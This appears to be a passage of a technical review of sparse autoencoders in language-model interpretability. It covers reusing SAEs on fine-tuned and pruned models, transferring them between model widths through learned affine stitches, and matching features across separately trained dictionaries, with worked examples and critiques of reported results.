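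Activation similarity takes little compute to measure and predicted the outcome in these two cases, but a high value doesn't guarantee stable features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the original SAEs on the fine-tuned models. Activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 throughout, but the similarity between the lists of feature strengths was much lower, especially in later layers. After 2,000 examples of a logical-inference task, it was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22.

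These results conflict less than they seem to. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% of the new activation's length, easily enough to push features across their thresholds. The studies also used different measures at different depths. The follow-up correlated each feature's strengths across many tokens at layer 8 of Mistral's 32, while Chopra compared all the features on each token and found the large drop near the end of a 26-layer model. A few features that change a lot can lower Chopra's measure while most features stay the same.

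*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) provides some evidence for that last possibility. It describes fine-tuning the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematical reasoning dataset and tracking SAE features at layer 25. Most of the shift was in a small subset of features connected with particular abilities. If this is typical, an unchanged SAE would be reliable for most topics and least reliable for whatever the fine-tuning taught.

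Direct tests on models trained heavily for reasoning are harder to find. *Resa* (2025) uses SAEs to pass reasoning ability from one model to another, but its main configurations first fine-tune an existing SAE on activations from the reasoning model rather than reusing it unchanged.

### Pruned models

The two pruning methods that come up most often are magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is usually around 50, while another is 1 and its input is around 0.2. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, but Wanda scores them 5 and 0.2 and removes the second, which contributes much less to the output.

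In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google's SAEs to the layer 12 residual stream of pruned Gemma models. The perplexity column shows how well each pruned model still predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
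| | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| | 50%, magnitude | over 1 million | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 2,359 | 0.369 | 52.9 |
| | 50%, magnitude | 303,290 | 0.533 | 57.9 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their old SAEs up to moderate sparsity, but the perplexity figures for Gemma 3 1B cast doubt on this. Removing half the weights with Wanda raised the loss from about 4.2 nats to 10.4, so the FVU of 0.024 was measured on a model that can barely predict text. The starting FVU of 0.011, from 11 active features, is also suspiciously low. When the same researchers trained their own SAEs on this layer with 64 active features, after rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, the FVU was 0.367. A few huge coordinates probably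 dominate the FVU without rescaling, and the SAE can rebuild those whether or not the rest of the activation makes sense.

The Gemma 2 2B figures are more informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 6 had a total FVU of 0.226 and an FVU of 0.238 outside the dominant direction, so the total is a good guide to the error outside that direction. The model and the SAE both still performed well at 30% Wanda pruning, but at 50% the SAE was noticeably worse, with more active features and a larger error.

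Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain Wanda's advantage with a bound. Let ΔW be the change to a layer's weight matrix and u the layer's input, and define the perturbation energy ε² as the average of ‖ΔW u‖². Their bound on the SAE's error is equivalent to

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L)ε,

where both errors are root-mean-square values and L limits how fast the SAE's output can change as its input changes. Splitting the inputs into principal directions vᵢ with average squared sizes λᵢ gives

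ε² = λ₁‖ΔW v₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔW v₂‖² + …

Damage therefore matters most along directions where the inputs have large components. Magnitude pruning ignores the λs. Wanda accounts for the size of each input coordinate but not for correlations between coordinates, and SparseGPT accounts for both.

The bound has two weaknesses. It requires a finite L, which the Gemma Scope SAEs in the main experiments don't have because JumpReLU makes a feature's strength jump at its threshold. The theory also ranks SparseGPT above Wanda, but Wanda did better on Gemma 2 2B. The prediction that magnitude pruning is worst matched the results much better. The average explained variance was 0.881 with no pruning, 0.863 with Wanda, 0.847 with SparseGPT and 0.793 with magnitude pruning.

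An SAE trained on the original model can perform about as well on a pruned version as an SAE trained on the pruned version itself. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of Gemma 2 2B's weights with Wanda and trained fresh SAEs on the result. On the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the fresh one 88.3%, but the original raised the loss by only 0.109 nats, compared with 0.172 for the fresh one. The gap in explained variance was wider for MLP outputs, where the original explained 63.1% and the fresh one 75.0%. The fresh SAE did worse on some measures even on the model it was trained for, so it may have been a weak baseline.

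### What good reconstruction misses

Fine-tuning can create a feature that the old SAE has no entry for. Suppose a chat model represents "I should decline this" along a new direction that accounts for 1% of the variance at some layer. Missing this direction would raise the SAE's FVU by only 0.01, which is easy to overlook. A few old features may also fire weakly to approximate the new direction, and their labels will then be misleading. Researchers can look for such new features directly with a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on both models.

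An old feature can also change its meaning while keeping its direction. If a feature for legal disclaimers starts firing on any dangerous request, reconstruction may not get worse. Researchers can catch this by running the same text through both models, comparing when the feature fires, and checking its label against the examples that activate it most strongly in the target model.

The two kinds of measure can diverge widely when a model is pruned. In experiments by Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), 50% magnitude pruning lowered a score for preserving Gemma 2 2B's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964 in the middle layers. A second test removes ten features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, and measures how much a classifier improves. The score on this test fell from 0.305 to 0.130. Some of the drop may come from damage to the model itself,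 because the comparison did not include an SAE trained on the pruned model.

Fine-tuning the SAE repairs reconstruction more reliably than it repairs individual features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on text each model had generated in the previous round, alongside control models trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAEs fitted the self-trained models progressively worse than the controls. In Gemma the extra damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19, the same trend with depth that Chopra found. Fine-tuning the SAEs closed most of the gap in reconstruction. In Pythia, however, a classifier limited to the single most informative feature still did worse than in the control, while one using every feature did about as well, which shows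 that the information was still present but spread across more features.

A simplified SAE without a sparsity rule shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with variance 9 along the main direction and 1 perpendicular to it, and the autoencoder keeps only the main direction. Its squared error is 1. If further training of the language model rotates the main direction by an angle θ, the old autoencoder's error becomes 1 + 8 sin²θ, which is 1.24 at 10 degrees. Retraining the autoencoder on the new activations brings the error back to 1.

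Now suppose the autoencoder keeps two directions, and a concept of strength 1 lies exactly along the first. The feature strengths are (1, 0). Turning both feature directions by 45 degrees within the same plane changes the strengths to about (0.71, −0.71), and the reconstruction is still perfect. A classifier that uses both features works as well as before, but neither feature represents the concept on its own any more. Fine-tuning can cause such mixing but doesn't have to, because a real SAE's sparsity rule works against it. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind after its SAEs were fine-tuned. Each sequence of models came from a single training run, so the contrast between Pythia and Gemma could be partly due to chance.

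## Mapping an autoencoder between models of different widths

A small model's SAE can't be applied directly to a larger model, because the larger model's activations have more dimensions than the SAE's encoder accepts. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the NeurIPS version of their paper, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) train two affine maps between the models' activations, one in each direction. Merging both maps into the SAE's weights gives an ordinary SAE for the larger model. They report that small and large models learn "highly similar" representation spaces, and that starting from a transferred SAE can let training on the larger model use 50% less compute. Their measurements support a weaker version of the similarity claim, and the compute saving holds only for someone who already has the smaller model's SAE or wants one anyway.

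Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models: Pythia-70M and 160M (widths 512 and 768), GPT-2 Small and Medium (768 and 1,024), and Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2,304 and 3,584). The two models in each pair share a tokenizer, so every token has an activation in both. They took all activations from the residual stream entering a layer. For each pair, they fixed a layer in the smaller model and picked the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with that layer's activations.

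### Fitting the two stitches

Let x be the smaller model's activation for a token and y the larger model's activation for the same token. Chen and colleagues write activations as rows, so the vector stands to the left of the matrix. The two stitches are

up(x) = xP↑ + b↑

down(y) = yP↓ + b↓.

For the Pythia pair, P↑ has 512 rows and 768 columns, and P↓ has 768 rows and 512 columns. Training adjusts both stitches together to reduce

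loss = MSE(up(x), y) + MSE(down(y), x) + α MSE(down(up(x)), x) + α MSE(up(down(y)), y),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms reward each stitch for predicting the other model's activation. The last two are an inversion penalty, which rewards the stitches for undoing each other. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1.

The inversion penalty matters because a map fitted only to predict will shrink its output whenever the prediction is imperfect. Suppose each model has a single coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction in either direction multiplies the input by 0.8, so a round trip multiplies it by 0.64. With the penalty at α = 1, the best multiplier rises to about 0.96 and the round trip multiplies the input by 0.92. The squared error of each one-way prediction rises only from 0.36 to about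 0.385. Without the penalty, an SAE placed between the two stitches would receive shrunken activations, and some of its features would fall below their thresholds.

The fourth term also has a more direct justification. If the smaller model's SAE were perfect, inserting it between the two stitches would change nothing, and the only error left would come from mapping y to the smaller model and back.

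Chen and colleagues trained the stitches on the first 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, cutting each sample to 512 tokens for a total of about 92 million. For Gemma, they cut each sample to 128 tokens because of memory and compute limits, for a total of about 23 million. They left out special tokens and went through the data twice, although they think once would probably be enough. The Pythia stitches have about 0.8 million parameters in total, while an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M has about 50 million, so fitting the stitches takes very little compute.

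They could instead have trained the stitches on next-token loss, by running the rest of the receiving model on each mapped activation, but they avoided this because it takes more compute. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also finds that training a map on the receiving network's task can produce activations far outside that network's normal range, even between layers with identical architecture. Training the map to match activations directly kept them in range whenever a match was possible. An SAE learns only from normal activations, so a map that lowers the loss by producing abnormal ones would be useless for transferring it.

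Direct matching has its own bias because squared error mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, as Chen and colleagues point out. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 therefore has almost no influence on the stitch.

### Predicting text with a stitched model

To test the stitches, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to its hookpoint, mapped the activations, and ran the other model's later layers on the result. They also tested round trips, which start and finish in the same model. The table gives the next-token loss in nats.

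| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 Small and Medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small → large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large → small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small → large → small | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large → small → large | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the stitches clearly preserve most of what the later layers need. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model, usually the smaller one, limits a stitched model's performance. The GPT-2 result fits this conclusion, since going from small to large gives almost exactly the small model's loss. But the Pythia hybrid is 0.39 nats worse than the small model alone and the Gemma hybrid is 0.76 nats worse, so the map itself must lose something that the later layers use.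 "Highly similar" seems too strong for these two pairs.

The round trip from small to large and back is nearly lossless, but this is weak evidence of similarity. Because the larger space has more dimensions, almost any up matrix, even a random one, has a down matrix that reverses it exactly, and the inversion penalty trains the stitches to form such a pair. Similarity therefore has to be judged by the one-way results.

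Chen and colleagues tested only models from the same family. Tedeschini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, extends the idea to Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. These models tokenize text differently, so one first has to align the text. The thesis reports that the hybrids lose about as much performance as hybrids within a family. But in its plots of the receiving model's activations, the stitched activations form a separate cluster from the model's own, even for the same tokens. An SAE might handle such activations badly. An affine map may also not be the best way to link families. On four models from different families, Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary predicted one model's activations from another's more accurately than affine stitches did, in all 12 directions.

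A close fit also doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the mapped activations. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M whose outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real activations. Zhang and Xin then replaced the larger model's activations with mapped ones while it answered questions that require combining several facts. The share of responses containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, the same as when they replaced the activations with zeros.

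Part of the problem was that the mapped vectors were too short. Zhang and Xin had fitted the map to activations scaled to length 1, so the mapped vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with about 69 for the model's own. Correcting the length raised the score only to 0.8%. The model could barely do the task to begin with, so this experiment is little evidence of how stitches perform on ordinary text. It does show that, as with fine-tuned models, vectors can have a high cosine and still differ in damaging ways.

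### Deriving the transferred SAE

Written for row vectors, the smaller model's SAE is

f = σ(xW + c)

x̂ = fV + b,

where each column of W is a feature's encoder direction, each row of V is its decoder direction, and σ is the sparsity rule. (W and V are the transposes of the E and D used earlier, and the encoder bias c already accounts for any subtraction of b from the input.)

To apply this SAE to the larger model's activation y, first map y down:

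x = yP↓ + b↓.

Then encode it with the original SAE:

f = σ((yP↓ + b↓)W + c).

Decode as usual:

x̂ = fV + b.

Finally, map the reconstruction up:

ŷ = (fV + b)P↑ + b↑.

Multiplying out the brackets in the second and fourth steps gives

f = σ(y(P↓W) + (b↓W + c))

ŷ = f(VP↑) + (bP↑ + b↑).

This has exactly the form of an SAE. Its weights are

- encoder matrix: P↓W
- encoder bias: b↓W + c
- decoder matrix: VP↑
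- decoder bias: bP↑ + b↑.

One can compute these four once, save them, and discard the stitches. For the Pythia pair with 32,768 features, P↓ is 768 × 512 and W is 512 × 32,768, so the new encoder is 768 × 32,768, the right shape for Pythia-160M.

Each encoder direction therefore passes through the down matrix, and each decoder direction through the up matrix. The stitches' biases change where the reconstruction is centered and when features activate, but not the directions. Chen and colleagues use the same rule to transfer single directions, such as those that steer a model toward answering in French.

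The new SAE keeps the old one's sparsity rule, with the same k or JumpReLU thresholds, because its scores are exactly those the old SAE would give to the mapped activation. This removes the scale problem that arises from applying an SAE to a model with larger activations, provided the down stitch gets the scale right.

The derivation works only if every step outside σ is affine, so it doesn't apply to the GPT-2 SAEs released with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024). These SAEs center each token's activation and rescale it to length 1, much like LayerNorm, a standard normalization step in transformers. Centering is linear and could be folded into the weights, but rescaling is nonlinear and could not. It maps both (3, −3) and (6, −6) to (0.71, −0.71), whereas any fixed matrix would map (6, −6) to twice its output for (3, −3).

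One way around this is to fit the stitches between normalized activations, then normalize each activation of the larger model before using the SAE and restore its length afterward. Chen and colleagues instead trained their own GPT-2 SAEs on unnormalized activations. The Gemma SAEs didn't have this problem because Lieberum and colleagues had already folded the SAEs' fixed scale into the weights.

### A worked example of the rank limit

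Take a source model of width 2 and a target model of width 3, with no biases. The stitches are

P↑ = rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0)

P↓ = rows (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0).

Mapping any source activation up to the wider model and back down returns it exactly. For example, (1, 0) maps up to (1, 0, 1) and then back down to (0.5 + 0.5, 0) = (1, 0).

The source SAE uses ReLU as its sparsity rule and has three features, whose encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), respectively. Mapping the decoder directions up gives (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1). Mapping the encoder directions through P↓ gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.5, 0, −0.5).

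Now give the transferred SAE the target activation (2, 1, 0). The scores are

- first feature: 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1
- second feature: 1
- third feature: −2 × 0.5 − 0 × 0.5 = −1, which ReLU sets to 0.

The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1). The error is (2, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, −1).

The stitches, not the source SAE, cause (2, 1, 0) to be reconstructed as (1, 1, 1). The down stitch maps (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1), which the source SAE reconstructs perfectly. But the down stitch maps the direction (1, 0, −1) to (0, 0), so the features cannot detect it, and no combination of the decoder directions can write it. The activation (0, 1, 2) also maps down to (1, 1), so it activates the same features at the same strengths and is also reconstructed as (1, 1, 1).

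Adding more features to the source dictionary would not help, because every transferred encoder and decoder direction would still have equal first and third coordinates. In general, the encoder and decoder matrices of a transferred SAE each have rank at most the source model's width. The directions in each matrix therefore leave at least 256 of 768 dimensions uncovered in Pythia-160M, 256 of 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium, and 1,280 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. How much this matters depends on how much the target model uses those dimensions.

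Transfer from a larger model to a smaller one has no such gap, because the larger model's dictionary can cover every dimension of the smaller space. However, it requires training the larger model's SAE first, which takes more compute.

### Results before further training

The table compares each SAE's performance on its original model with its performance on the larger model, with no training beyond fitting the stitches.

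| | Pythia 70M → 160M | GPT-2 Small → Medium | Gemma 2 2B → 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.42 |
| Loss increase (nats) | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.50 → 0.85 |
| L0 | 16 → 16 | 32 → 32 | 77.2 → 74.7 |
| Dead features | 5.2% → 2.9% | under 1% → under 1% | 1.5% → 3.5% |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as better than random but certainly worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. A loss increase of 2.16 nats means that Pythia-160M assigns the correct next token about 12% of the probability it normally would. The figure is 38% for GPT-2 Medium and 43% for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs cannot be used as they are if the model must still work when reconstructions replace its activations.

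Two of the measures look better. Few features are dead, so nearly all respond to something in the larger model, though not necessarily to the same thing as in the smaller model. The Gemma SAE, whose L0 is free to vary, activates almost the same number of features in both models. A down stitch with the wrong scale would probably have changed that number.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the rank limit partly explains the poor reconstruction. Their round trips from the larger model to the smaller one and back allow a rough check of this, because they force the larger model's activations through the smaller model's width without using an SAE. The table compares the resulting loss increase with the increase the SAE causes on the smaller model.

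| Loss increase (nats) | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip without an SAE | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| SAE on its original model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the two | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Transferred SAE | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Loss increases are not strictly additive, particularly across different models. Still, the rank limit explains little of the increase in Pythia and GPT-2, and at least three-quarters remains unexplained even after adding the SAE's ordinary error. In Gemma, the two causes together explain nearly all of it.

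The missing part is probably lost because the SAE runs on mapped activations rather than real ones. The inversion penalty favors a down stitch that stores information about the larger model in directions the smaller model hardly uses. The up stitch can recover that information when applied directly after the down stitch, but an SAE placed between them has no features for those directions and discards it. The Pythia and GPT-2 SAEs may be affected more because they keep only 16 and 32 features per token, but the experiments do not separate this from other differences between the models.

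A better stitch would not close the whole gap, because the transferred SAE has the same number of features as the original. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

### Continuing to train the transferred SAE

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. This training can overcome the rank limit because the reconstruction error includes the missing directions. In the worked example, the error (1, 0, −1) pushes the first feature's decoder direction from (1, 0, 1) toward something like (1.1, 0, 0.9), a direction the transfer could not have produced.

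Chen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, starting either from random weights or from an SAE transferred from Pythia-70M. They used five dictionary sizes, from 4,096 to 65,536 features, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) each run needed to reach a given explained variance. At thresholds of around 90%, the runs that started from a transferred SAE needed about 30–50% fewer FLOPs, including those used for the stitch. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but not on Gemma.

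Starting from a transferred SAE saved no compute overall when the dictionary was small. The stitch takes the same compute at any dictionary size, while an SAE takes more as the number of features grows. On Pythia-160M, the stitch takes about 1% of the compute of a full training run at 32,768 features, but about 9% at 4,096. A small SAE that reaches its target early in the run has little chance to save that much.

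The decoder directions also moved less during training when they were initialized by transfer than when they were initialized at random. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stitch places features near their final positions. That is plausible, but training could also have settled on a nearby solution that isn't the best one. The comparison used explained variance, so it doesn't show whether the resulting features are as easy to interpret or whether the old labels still apply.

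### When the saving is real

The 30–50% figure leaves out the cost of the source SAE. Chen and colleagues give these estimates for SAEs with 32,768 features:

- SAE on Pythia-70M, the source: 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs
- SAE on Pythia-160M from scratch: 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs
- both stitches: 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

If the 30–50% saving applies to the full run on Pythia-160M, the total compute depends on which autoencoders someone already has and which they want. The table gives compute in units of 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

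| Situation | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The source SAE already exists | 12.0 | 6.0 to 8.4 |
| Someone wants SAEs on both models | 20.2 | 14.2 to 16.6 |
| Someone wants only the target SAE | 12.0 | 14.2 to 16.6 |

The full saving applies in the first case and falls to about 18–30% of the total in the second. In the third, transfer takes 18–38% more compute than training the target SAE from scratch, so training a small SAE just to speed up one larger one isn't worthwhile for someone starting with nothing.

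For dictionaries of equal size trained on equal amounts of text, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the model's width. If transfer saves 50%, training a source SAE for a single target reduces total compute only if the source model is less than half as wide as the target. None of the three pairs meets this condition, and a narrower source would leave more of the target's dimensions out of reach at the start. Using one source SAE for several targets is more promising. With the Pythia compute figures, the savings cover the source SAE's training with two targets if each saves 50%, and with three if each saves 30%. Many people don't need to train a source SAE at all, because public suites such as Gemma Scope already provide them.

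The published compute figures don't match the stated length of the training runs. Chen and colleagues describe a full SAE run as 4 billion tokens in 120,000 steps. Training an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M takes about 250 million FLOPs per token, so 4 billion tokens would take about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, eight times the published figure. The published figure fits 120,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about half a billion tokens. The same is true of the source SAE, so neither the ratio between the two figures nor the table above would change. If the runs did use 4 billion tokens, the stitch would be an even smaller part of the total compute.

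### Costs that the comparison leaves out

All these estimates assume that the activations are already on disk, so they exclude the compute needed to run the language models. For Pythia, this omission makes little difference to the SAE estimates, because running Pythia-160M as far as its hookpoint takes roughly 57 million FLOPs per token, less than a quarter of what SAE training takes. It makes more difference to the estimate for the stitch, which needs activations from both models. Generating these would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, five times as much as fitting the stitch but only about 6% of a full SAE run.

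With larger models, running the model takes more compute than training the SAE. Computing the activations at layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B takes around 13 billion FLOPs per token, roughly 20 times what it takes to train an SAE with 16,000 features on them. If activations are generated during training, stopping a run early also saves the compute for running the model, so the percentage saving should hold for the whole job. If a team has already stored activations to train many SAEs, a shorter run saves only the much smaller amount of compute used to train the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations because they calculated that 10 to 100 days of storage is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

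Dead features are another drawback. To keep the FLOP estimates simple, Chen and colleagues turned off the auxiliary loss that normally revives them. Larger source dictionaries then had more dead features. The transferred SAEs inherited these, and even after training they had more dead features than SAEs that started from random weights. So a transferred SAE could reach 90% explained variance sooner but have fewer usable features.

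The auxiliary loss would probably reduce this problem. Gao and colleagues used it and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Only 7% of the features in their dictionary of 16 million were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without such measures. Chen and colleagues suggest the same remedy but did not test it. Someone using their method could also replace the dead features with random ones before training. Either change might alter the saving, since the auxiliary loss adds computation and would help both starting points.

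### Whether the advantage lasts

Chen and colleagues summarize the training runs with a power law,

reconstruction error ≈ A × C^(−β),

where C is the compute spent on training. A larger β means that the error falls faster as compute increases.

| Target model | Starting point | A | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Random | 41.2 | 0.16 |
| | Transferred | 18.5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Random | 42.3 | 0.15 |
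| | Transferred | 5.0 | 0.10 |

In both models the transferred start has the smaller β, so its advantage shrinks as training continues. Taken literally, the Pythia fits imply that a transferred start can match a 10¹⁵-FLOP run from scratch with 54% less compute, and that this saving falls to 37% at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 12% at 10¹⁷. These percentages are very sensitive to rounding in β, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. If the trend is real, transfer mainly helps short training runs, and a long enough run from random weights would catch up.

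But the flatter slope could also come from how Chen and colleagues fitted the curves, because their formula assumes that the error can fall to zero. Gao and colleagues found that adding a fixed minimum error substantially improved the fit of such curves. Suppose the minimum is 0.05, and doubling the compute removes 10% of whatever error lies above it. An SAE with an error of 0.15 improves by 0.010, or 6.7%, while one with an error of 0.10 improves by 0.005, or 5%. The better SAE appears to improve more slowly, although both follow the same rule.

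Chen and colleagues did not have enough long runs to estimate the minimum error. They argue that this doesn't matter for comparing the two starting points, because the minimum is the same for both. That is reasonable for judging which SAE is ahead after a given amount of compute, but leaving out the minimum still distorts the two slopes by different amounts. Longer runs from both starting points, with the auxiliary loss turned on, would show whether the transferred SAE stays ahead or only leads early in training.

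## Matching features of separately trained autoencoders

If two models already have SAEs, as Gemma 2 2B and 9B do, one can match features that respond to the same text instead of transferring an SAE from one model to the other. A label written for one feature in a pair may then serve for both. Matching can also help test whether two models have learned the same features, but mismatches are hard to interpret because two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features too.

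### How to pair the features

One way to match features is to run the same text through both models and record how strongly every feature fires on every token. This gives each feature a list of numbers, most of them zero. The next step is to correlate every source feature's list with every target feature's list. Correlation is unaffected by differences in scale, and it doesn't require comparing decoder directions, which have different coordinates in the two models. But both models must split the text into the same tokens, so the method normally requires two models with the same tokenizer.

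This invented table shows the correlations for three features from each model.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Source B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Source C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Matching each source feature to its most correlated target assigns target 1 to both A and B. A greedy one-to-one method matches the pair with the highest correlation in the table (A with 1), removes that row and column, and repeats. B then gets target 2 and C gets target 3, for a total correlation of 1.45. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, which is A with 2, B with 1 and C with 3, for a total of 1.90. Compared with the greedy assignment, A's correlation is 0.10 lower and B's is 0.55 higher.

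All three methods pair C with a target feature, although none resembles it, so the next step is to discard weak pairs. With a cutoff of 0.5, the greedy method keeps one pair and the Hungarian algorithm keeps two. The choice of method usually matters less on real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs trained on the same model and found that the sets of features matched by best matches and by the Hungarian algorithm had an overlap of 97.8%.

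The last step is to compare how the remaining features' decoder directions are arranged in each model. Two common measures are SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) and RSA (representational similarity analysis). SVCCA reduces each model's directions to their main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly across the feature pairs, and averages their correlations. RSA measures the distance between every two features within each model, then compares the rankings of those distances between models. If the "January" feature is closer to "February" than to "Paris" in both models, the RSA score goes up. Rotating one model's space changes neither score, but RSA is stricter because SVCCA also tolerates stretching.

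### Similarity between models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to residual-stream SAEs, mostly public ones. They paired each feature with its best match, then dropped pairs that fired on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs that had a feature in common with another pair. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

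| Models and layers | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA, matched | RSA, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 11, Gemma 2 9B layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Middle layers generally scored highest, and layer 0 did no better than chance. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for related words. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. The match was weaker for 21 features for countries in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

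The random pairs show that the high scores depend on matching the right features. But the scores cover only the pairs that passed the filter, so they don't measure how much of the two dictionaries matches. For the two Pythia layers above, 4,796 pairs passed out of 32,768 features, or 15%. The filter also selects features that fire on the same words, so some of the shared arrangement may reflect vocabulary more than abstract concepts. The text sample was small, at 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would probably not fire in either sample, so it could not be matched even if the other model had an identical feature.

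As another control, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights everywhere except the embeddings. These SAEs had very little in common with those from the real model, and only 1% of pairs remained after filtering. But the SAEs in this test were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones. With so little training, only 2–4% of pairs remained even in comparisons between real models, so the 1% should be compared with that range rather than with 20%.

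### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP block in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Since the activations came from one model, they could compare feature directions by cosine similarity. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

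Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia site, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted where the feature fires. The algorithm had paired it with a feature that fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1.

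Gerasimov and colleagues found a higher figure. Across 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other SAEs. Part of the difference probably comes from their looser criterion, which required only that two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but they also used a different model, a different site and smaller dictionaries. Repeatability depended heavily on the sparsity rule, and ReLU with an L1 penalty again gave the most repeatable features.

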